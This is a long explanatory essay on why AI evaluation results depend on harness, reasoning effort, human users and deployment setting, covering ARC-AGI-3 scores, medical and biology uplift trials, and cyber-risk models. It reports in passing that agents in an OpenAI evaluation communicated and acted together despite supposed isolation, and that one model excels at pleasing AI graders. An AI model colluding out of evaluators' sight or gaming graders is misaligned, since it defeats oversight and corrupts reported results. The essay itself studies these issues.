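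The scores of the best and worst reasoning-effort settings are 45 points apart in the standard harness but only 3 points apart in the adapted one. An evaluator who used only one harness would therefore conclude that reasoning effort matters enormously or hardly at all, depending on which they used. The model also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, so more effort did not always help. The highest setting was the cheapest in both harnesses, probably because better reasoning about a game leads to fewer wasted turns.

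A reader could get the budget wrong by relying on ARC Prize's testing policy, which sets a limit of $10,000 per run. All 12 of these totals exceed that limit. An evaluation report should therefore state what the evaluators spent as well as what their rules allowed.

Extra reasoning can even hide an ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that scored 7.9 percent on 500 competition mathematics problems with its "thinking" mode on. On 93 percent of the problems, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. GPT-6 Astra then edited 0.016 percent of the model's weights, and the score rose to 48.1 percent. But the unedited model scores between 44 and 52 percent with thinking mode off and the same token limit. When GPT-6 Astra edited a Google model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8 percent to 7.7 percent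 at most. Someone who tested Qwen only with thinking mode on would have underestimated its mathematical ability and then mistaken the repair for new skill.

On ordinary benchmarks, the effort setting can decide which model comes first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, reports that this lead came at a higher cost. Fable scored 64.6 for $26.54 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.1 for $4, so six Astra runs would cost less than one Fable run.

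Repeated runs matter most when a single success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that steals a secret file from a practice network in 30 percent of its runs would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of succeeding at least once in six runs. This formula overstates the attacker's chances if all the attempts fail for the same reason, such as a step the model can never manage, or if the first failure raises an alarm. Still, the same model on the same network could have a 30 percent or an 88 percent chance of success, depending only on whether the attacker's budget covers one run or six.

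### Whether the ranking of models changes

In the November 2026 results, a better harness did not add the same amount to every score, so the gaps between models depend on which harness evaluators use. The standard scores below come from Faisal and the others from ARC Prize's *Results* page. That page does not label the harness, but its figures for Astra and Gemini match the adapted scores that Faisal gives.

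| Model | Standard harness | *Results* page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Fable and Astra change places, but this is weak evidence because the right-hand scores are close together and ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once. The narrowing is much clearer, as the gap between first and last falls from 31 points to less than 3. Some of the narrowing was unavoidable, since Fable could gain at most 19 points and Gemini could gain 50. Still, anyone choosing a model from the left-hand column would see a large difference that is almost absent from the right-hand one.

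Comparisons over time are also misleading if the harness changes partway. The *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. The first score came from the official harness, while the second matches the score from the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the official harness, so the like-for-like gain is about 55 points. That is still a very large improvement, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI used the higher score to announce the era of artificial general intelligence.

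### From benchmarks to real work

A high score on a benchmark index doesn't guarantee that people will find a model useful. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, but most of the feedback on Astra was negative.

The tasks and the way of judging them changed together here, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of the setup as the ARC-AGI-3 comparison does. A possible explanation for Astra's poor reception is that it has the skills but applies them to the wrong goal. Mowshowitz finds it brilliant at hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what a user wants. If this explanation is right, users would notice a weakness that automatic grading tends to miss.

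Two models that score equally on an index can also perform differently on other tasks. Mowshowitz notes that Astra is well ahead of Fable on GDPx, a benchmark whose tasks include healthcare and insurance work, and that most of Astra's gains are in fields that draw heavily on science. A company choosing between the two would learn more from testing them on its own tasks than from the index or GDPx.

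Evaluators are sometimes wrong about the setup. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated and acted together, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The evaluators were therefore testing a group rather than single agents.

### Does an ability exist apart from the setup?

These results strongly suggest that a score means little without its setup. With the model fixed, changing the memory moved scores by 30 points, changing the reasoning effort by 45 and changing the harness by 82. Readers need to know the harness, the effort setting, the money spent, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. ARC Prize's two labels cover the harness well.

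The evidence does not establish the stronger conclusion that a model has no ability apart from a setup. A stone has a mass even though weighing it requires a scale and a bad scale gives a bad reading. Similarly, the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol may have contained everything it needed to play the games well, and the official harness may have prevented it from doing so. This display reading of capability explains the results at least as well as the view that each harness created a new ability.

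Evaluators cannot correct for a harness by subtracting a fixed amount, as they could for a scale that always reads two kilograms too high, because a harness helps some models more than others and changes the effect of reasoning effort. They could still describe a model by a profile instead of a single number, recording separately how well it plays when it remembers its reasoning and when it has only its own notes. Both abilities could be stable properties of the weights. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore stronger evidence against a single score that is independent of the setup than against abilities that are independent of it.

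If an ability belongs to the model, different setups should give increasingly similar results as evaluators get better at elicitation. Some results fit this. In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort level, and several models reached 95 percent or more with harnesses from separate teams. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

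More capable models may also need less help from the harness. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for noting the positions of objects and the moves it planned. When ARC Prize tested the model in a third harness that let it run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. Such tools widen what the model can reach from its starting position, which Sharkey and colleagues call its reachable capabilities. The gap between the standard and adapted scores shrank from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is consistent with newer models making better use of a plain setup, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

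This evidence is limited because scores on ARC-AGI-3 cannot go above 100 percent. Any two harnesses good enough to reach that ceiling will get the same score, even if one would be far better on harder problems. A better experiment would use tasks that no system has come close to completing, such as a long attack on a well-defended practice network, and ask several teams to build harnesses independently with the same budget. If their best results were close together, evaluators could have some confidence that they were near the model's limit for that budget. If each new harness still beat the last, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the best score would be only a lower bound on that limit.

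## How far do results depend on the people using the system?

No human took part in the ARC-AGI-3 runs after they began, but many of the benefits and dangers that evaluators test for arise when a person asks a model for help and acts on the answer. The outcome then depends on what the person asks, which answers they believe and what they can do with them. Medical advice is a common case. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

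### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people with such decisions. The University of Oxford led the randomized trial, which included 1,298 adults living in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had in mind. The researchers counted a course of action as correct if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on, and a list as correct if it contained at least one condition that four other doctors had judged relevant.

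Three groups of participants used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. They chose a course of action about as well as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

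### Where the conversations failed

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants left out some of the information the models needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Patients often leave things out with doctors too, because they don't know which symptoms matter, but doctors learn to ask about them.

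Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models were also inconsistent. When two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages, it advised one to rest in a dark room and correctly told the other to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

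The models' scores on medical exam questions would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on these questions, while the participants who used it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, in scenarios where the simulated patients did 10 percentage points better, real participants chose the right course of action only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated.

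One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario pairs, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people left out different symptoms and asked for help in different ways. A language model playing a patient also has medical knowledge that most patients lack, which probably helps it choose what to mention and which advice to accept.

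### Whose ability the figures describe

The fall from 94.9 percent to under 34.5 percent in the Oxford trial is a different kind of comparison from the ICF's gap between capacity and performance, though the two look similar. An ICF coder records capacity and performance for the same person in two environments. In the trial, the subject changed as well as the environment, because 94.9 percent describes a model and the figure under 34.5 percent describes people who had a model to help them.

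Some of the trial's other figures allow comparisons that keep the subject the same, whether that is the model or the participant. The rate at which the model mentioned a relevant condition fell from 94.9 percent, when it had the scenario, to about 69 percent, when it had to learn the symptoms from a participant. For participants, the right comparison is between people with a chatbot and people without one. The remaining fall, from 69 percent to under 34.5 percent, occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. An evaluator could blame the model for some of it, because the model had mixed good suggestions with bad ones, but the people made the final choice.

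Even the figure for the models "alone" depended on people, because doctors had written out the patient's symptoms and history in a clear document. A patient at home has no such document to paste into a chatbot.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains mathematically why a more accurate AI does not always make a person more accurate. The person's accuracy also depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with what the person already knows, and on how the person combines the two. Depending on these factors, the most accurate choice may be the person and AI together, the AI alone, or the person alone.

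### Newer models and trained users

The Oxford trial used three models from 2024, and the researchers collected data between August and October that year. The trial therefore shows little about how well people would do with today's much more capable models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they think it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

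A larger trial may help answer this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a completed study in which 6,360 people used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1, on one of 48 scenarios. The results do not appear to be public, and the models are nearly two years old.

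Google has tried a chatbot that interviews the patient, which might solve the problem of missing information. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, though they corrected or added to up to six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. It is reasonable evidence that such a chatbot can work under supervision, but it doesn't show that patients do better with it.

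Recent general-purpose models often give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models four scripted cases that begin with a vague message. In one, the patient blames vomiting on food poisoning and later reveals that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin. In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, it never did so in 12 runs. But even with that instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The experiment was small and had no human participants, but it suggests that developers could prevent some of the failures seen in Oxford by changing a system's instructions, without a better model or better-informed patients.

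A test without people can also make a model look worse than it is. One study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, attribute that result to the test, which forced the model to pick one of four letters and kept it from asking questions.

Users with medical training may gain much more than the public. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. The trial also used different cases and a different method from the Oxford study, so training may not explain the whole contrast. Bean and colleagues cite another study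 in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone.

### Novices and biological work

Evaluators who study biological weapons also need to know a model's "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with the AI than with the other means they have. A written test given to the model alone cannot measure this directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions a virology test on which the leading model beat 94 percent of expert virologists, but a beginner using the same model might not know what to ask.

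Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some with a 13-hour limit. After statistical adjustment, beginners with only the internet were right about 5 percent of the time, and those who also had several AI models were right over 17 percent of the time. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with results for experts, the beginners with AI did better than experts without it.

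However, the models often scored even higher without the beginners. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, experts scored 33 percent, and beginners with AI scored 25 percent. Beginners with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 28 percent to 21 percent. This is weak evidence that people improve the results, because a few participants had found questions from that test online.

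The tasks described above required no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model a complex virology procedure.

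Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

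The results of the laboratory trial and the computer-based trial can both be right. Part of the difference between them is due to manual skill, which people learn better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues checked for one task whether the participants who used the models most were more likely to succeed, and they were not.

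The written tests probably explain some of the difference. *LABBench2* (2026) made an older biology benchmark more realistic, for example by requiring models to find information in files and write their own answers. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model and type of task. No users took part, so a model's score on an easier test can overstate its usefulness even before a beginner uses it.

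### Software developers

METR ran a similar trial in ordinary work in early 2025. Experienced programmers picked tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

METR (2026) then reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the original study, tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

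METR does not trust these figures, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. AI probably saves the most time for the missing developers and tasks, so METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than measured. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and a fixed set of tasks.

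Other uplift trials could face the same problem. A control group needs people who are willing to work without AI, and as AI becomes an ordinary tool, such people will be harder to find and less typical.

### What an uplift figure measures

Suppose the success rate is p₁ with AI and p₀ without it. Evaluators can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = p₁ − p₀  ratio = p₁ / p₀

In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners' success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with assistance, or about 3.4 times the rate without it. They describe assisted beginners as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, p / (1 − p), which is larger than the ratio of success rates.

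The choice between a ratio and a difference matters most when success is rare. If AI raised a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the ratio would be 3, but the difference would be only 0.2 percentage points. That increase would hardly matter among ten people who tried, but it would mean about 20 more successes among 10,000.

Uplift also depends on what the control group has. Comparing AI users with people who have only the internet shows what the AI adds to the web, but a developer about to release a model may want to know what it adds to the models people already have. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous biological task with either an early version of the company's Beam model or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in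 a laboratory. This kind of comparison helps judge the effect of one release, but it could show no uplift even if both models are dangerous. The total risk could also grow in small steps if each developer compared its model only with the previous one.

Results also depend on who takes part in a study. Hong and colleagues recruited mainly undergraduates, so their result may not apply to trained biologists. An average also doesn't show how users differ, including in how vulnerable they are to harm.

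Rare successes require large trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly n people, where

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6 percent of the control group succeeded. At that rate, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group. If only 1 percent succeeded without AI, it would take about 2,300 per group. Finding no significant difference in a trial of 153 people is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Evaluators can get more information from the same number of people by counting the steps each person completes, but they must then assume that people who get further are more likely to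 finish eventually.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power. Drawing on its pilot study, it concludes that a detailed description of how AI changes people's behavior is more useful, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description does help to explain a result, as the Oxford transcripts show, but developers who set danger levels in advance face yes-or-no decisions about release, and they would be guessing without a reliable estimate of the effect.

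Uplift trials are also expensive and slow. In the laboratory trial, participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. Its results appeared six months after the last session. The Oxford trial's results also took about six months to appear as a preprint, and were published in *Nature Medicine* ten months later. Developers release new models faster than that, so by the time a trial's results are published, many people have usually replaced the models it tested. Evaluators can repeat a model-only test on each new model, but they must then guess how much of any improvement will reach users.

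### When each kind of test misleads

Testing a model alone overstates its danger when a person would also have to do things the test leaves out to cause harm. Experts usually write the questions in biology benchmarks, and they know the technical terms and which details to include. A beginner has to work out what to ask, spot errors in the answer and then carry out the instructions by hand. If most beginners fail at any of these steps, a model can outscore virologists on a benchmark and still do little to improve what beginners achieve.

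A trial with novices understates the danger when the likely attacker is more capable than the participants. An attacker might have scientific training, more than eight weeks, or long practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because someone could connect a model to better tools or to laboratory automation. A low success rate is also less reassuring if many people try. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials, which made that part of the work easier than it would be for a real attacker.

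A novice trial is least informative when the AI can do the task without the person. If an agent can break into a network by itself, the user only has to start it, so their lack of hacking skill offers little protection. Similarly, on the questions Zhang and colleagues used, beginners who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Copying a model's answer takes little skill, so as people learn to trust the models on such tasks, their results will probably approach the model's own. The score a model gets by itself is therefore a better guide to future danger than the score of today's beginners for harms that someone can cause entirely on a computer. Evaluators still need to include people when they test for harms that require laboratory work.

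## How does a capability become a harm?

A person who completes a dangerous task with an AI's help has not necessarily hurt anyone. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, patients suffer only if the staff cannot treat them without the computers the criminal reaches. To predict harm, an evaluator therefore needs to know about the hospital as well as the model and the criminal.

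### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) propose three layers of safety evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Each layer takes in more of the AI system's setting than the one before. The researchers borrowed the approach from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to look for ways each component could fail and add up the results to assess the whole plant. That method works poorly where people and software interact freely, because an accident can then happen without any component failing.

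A capability evaluation tests the AI system or one of its components. To study misinformation, for example, an evaluator can ask a chatbot a thousand factual questions and count the false answers. The test is easy to repeat, and a developer can run it before release. A high count is an early sign of risk, but it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the false answers or act on them.

To find out how a capability becomes a harm, researchers have to study people using the system. A human-interaction evaluation might test whether readers believe a false answer, whether a warning label helps, and whether some groups are easier to mislead than others. Some effects build up only with repeated use, so a one-hour experiment would miss them. Even a long experiment can't show what happens when millions of people rely on the same system.

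Evaluations of systemic impact assess effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as whether people still trust the news. They can detect effects too small to see in individuals. If a chatbot changed the vote of one person in a thousand, a trial with 500 participants would almost certainly not detect it, but in a country with 50 million voters it would change 50,000 votes. But many of these effects appear only after release, when much else is changing too, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

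The scheme looks like the ICF's progression from body functions to participation, but its layers describe different subjects, first the AI, then its users and then society. Results from different layers therefore can't be subtracted from one another, and the same is true of the Oxford trial's figures for models and for people.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters of the evaluations tested only text. Evaluators have since made some progress. The uplift trials in biology and medicine belong to the human-interaction layer, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) welcomes more realistic capability tests, such as the practice networks of the UK's AI Security Institute.

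Several recent papers still describe the old pattern. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current evaluations for focusing on isolated outputs and fixed benchmarks. According to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), most evaluations test single responses, although psychological harm develops over many turns. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that features such as web search change a model's output in ways that a test of accuracy alone can miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Most of these papers propose new tests, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. A new count like the one from 2023 would better show how much has changed.

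### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters often summarize risk with a formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking and how likely it is. Exposure is the number of people and buildings in the area, and vulnerability is how easily the shaking injures or damages them. A strong earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody, because exposure is zero. The formula multiplies the three quantities because harm needs all of them, but it is not an exact law, since they have no natural units.

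In the hospital case, the hazard is a capable model available to someone willing to misuse it. Exposure depends on which hospital machines an attacker can reach from the internet. Vulnerability includes unpatched software flaws, missing backups, and patients who cannot wait for treatment. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe model capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that AI developers' safety rules set thresholds for capability, while aviation has thresholds for risk. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. An engineer can check whether a backup system brings a plane within that limit. An AI developer whose threshold is a benchmark score can't similarly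 check whether a content filter is good enough, because the filter doesn't change what the model can do.

### When protection changes the effect of capability

Suppose criminals try to break into 100 hospitals, using either a weaker or a stronger model. The hospitals have either fixed the known flaws in their software or not. The numbers of successful break-ins in this table are invented.

| | Flaws left open | Flaws repaired |
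|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 1 |
| Stronger model | 50 | 5 |

Switching to the stronger model adds 40 break-ins where the flaws are open but only 4 where the hospitals have repaired them. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. To write it as an equation, let C be 1 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker one, and let P be 1 for repaired flaws and 0 for open ones:

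break-ins = 10 + 40C − 9P − 36CP

The last term is the interaction. Without it, the equation would predict 41 break-ins by the stronger model at repaired hospitals, but the true number is 5.

The interaction also means that the harm can't be divided neatly between the model and its setting. Moving from the safest cell of the table to the most dangerous one adds 49 break-ins. The stronger model alone would add 4 and the open flaws alone would add 9. The other 36 happen only when both are present, so nobody can say what share of them is due to the model.

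Whether an interaction appears depends on the scale. The stronger model multiplies break-ins by five in both columns, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. This could support the case for measuring the model alone, because if greater capability always multiplied harm by the same factor, evaluators could estimate that factor once and apply it in every setting.

But they would have to check that the factor is constant. Suppose the stronger model can also find flaws that nobody has recorded. Repairing the known ones would then help much less, and the number in the last cell might be 40 instead of 5. The stronger model would multiply break-ins by 5 in one column and by 40 in the other. An evaluator who knew only the other three numbers could not tell whether the last was 5 or 40. That is a good reason to test protections again with each new model.

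### From benchmark scores to estimated damage

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and other organizations have tried to put real numbers on such a chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They worked in six steps:

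1. They chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method.
2. They broke each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. They estimated these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. They picked two benchmarks as indicators of AI capability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.
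5. They asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. They drew many random samples from the experts' estimates and combined them into a range for the total damage.

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the calculation without AI is

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4 percent chance of success is low because an attack has many steps and, in the model, all of them must succeed. Ten steps with a 76 percent chance each would give about the same chance overall. If AI raised each step's chance to 86 percent, the attack would succeed 22 percent of the time, and the damage would more than triple even if nothing else changed. Modest help at every step can therefore increase the damage more than a large improvement at one step.

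In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. No single quantity explained the increase across scenarios. Today's models are much stronger, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The link between benchmarks and damage is probably the weakest part. Nine human experts gave estimates for the small-business scenario, but for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans estimated a far larger increase in damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. Some of the links are also hard to believe. For example, the estimated size of a ransom depends on Cybench, partly because Cybench contains cryptography puzzles, although the researchers doubt that the two are closely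 related.

Another weakness is that the model assumes attackers get full use of the AI despite its safeguards and defenders don't improve their own security in response. Because it holds protection fixed, it fills in only one column of the hospital table. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This factor would be easy to add but hard to estimate.

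Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, list further problems with such models. Most of these models treat their quantities as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ten quantities form 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate them all. The results are also difficult to test. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to help prevent have not happened.

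Some records exist for ordinary ransomware. When Murray and colleagues scaled up their estimate without AI to all ransomware criminals, they got about $600 million a year in ransoms, against a reported $813 million for 2024. That is encouraging for the estimate without AI, but it doesn't test the part of the model that concerns AI. For now, the method is useful mainly because experts have to state their assumptions as numbers, so others can see exactly where they disagree.

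### The same advice for different people

Vulnerability also matters when nobody intends harm. Advice to put all one's savings toward a debt may be sensible for someone with a secure job but could leave someone with irregular work unable to pay the rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied how much such differences affect a safety rating.

Researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, using questions that were based on Reddit posts and included no details about the user. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have a low income, a chronic illness and few people to turn to. Another OpenAI model, o3, then rated each piece of advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user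 and once for each client.

| User | Rating of the same advice |
|---|---|
| Generic user, no profile | 5 (safe) |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | About 4 for health, about the same as for a generic user for money |
| High vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

This is another interaction, because giving the judge a profile made little difference to the rating for users with low vulnerability but lowered it by two points for those with high vulnerability. A developer that reported only the generic rating would call its product safe and overlook the users most likely to be harmed.

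Real users might protect themselves by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new advice. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, which still left a gap of about one point. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, though the two lists largely overlapped.

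The main reason for caution is that Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the AI judge's ratings at scale against human experts. An AI that has read about a client's debts and illness may lower its rating because the profile sounds worrying, whether or not the advice would hurt that client. The researchers take some reassurance from finding the same pattern for three models and two subjects, but the same judge rated all of them, so a bias in the judge would also produce that pattern. The study also tested single questions instead of conversations, and no real users followed the advice. It is good evidence that ratings depend on whom the rater has in mind, but weaker evidence about how much harm the advice would do.

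An evaluator can still act on the finding by adding a few profiles to a test, which takes little work, and human experts could check a sample of the ratings. Choosing the profiles is harder, because no small set can represent everyone who asks a chatbot about money.

### Twice as many software flaws

The effect of a capability on a whole population can look very different from its effect in a test. AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the public list of known flaws, counted 48,150 new entries in all of 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by the morning of 14 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

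VulnCheck also finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of the flaws, much as before. That sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a larger total is a larger number:

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 674  0.014 × 97,664 ≈ 1,367

If the share is right, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, with six weeks of the year still to go.

Other counts show a change in the same direction but of a different size. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Cisco's security researchers of the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Additions to that list rose by 37 percent while published flaws rose by 105 percent. By this measure, the number of exploited flaws grew, but their share of published flaws fell by a third. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that a much narrower count by Google's researchers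 reached 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

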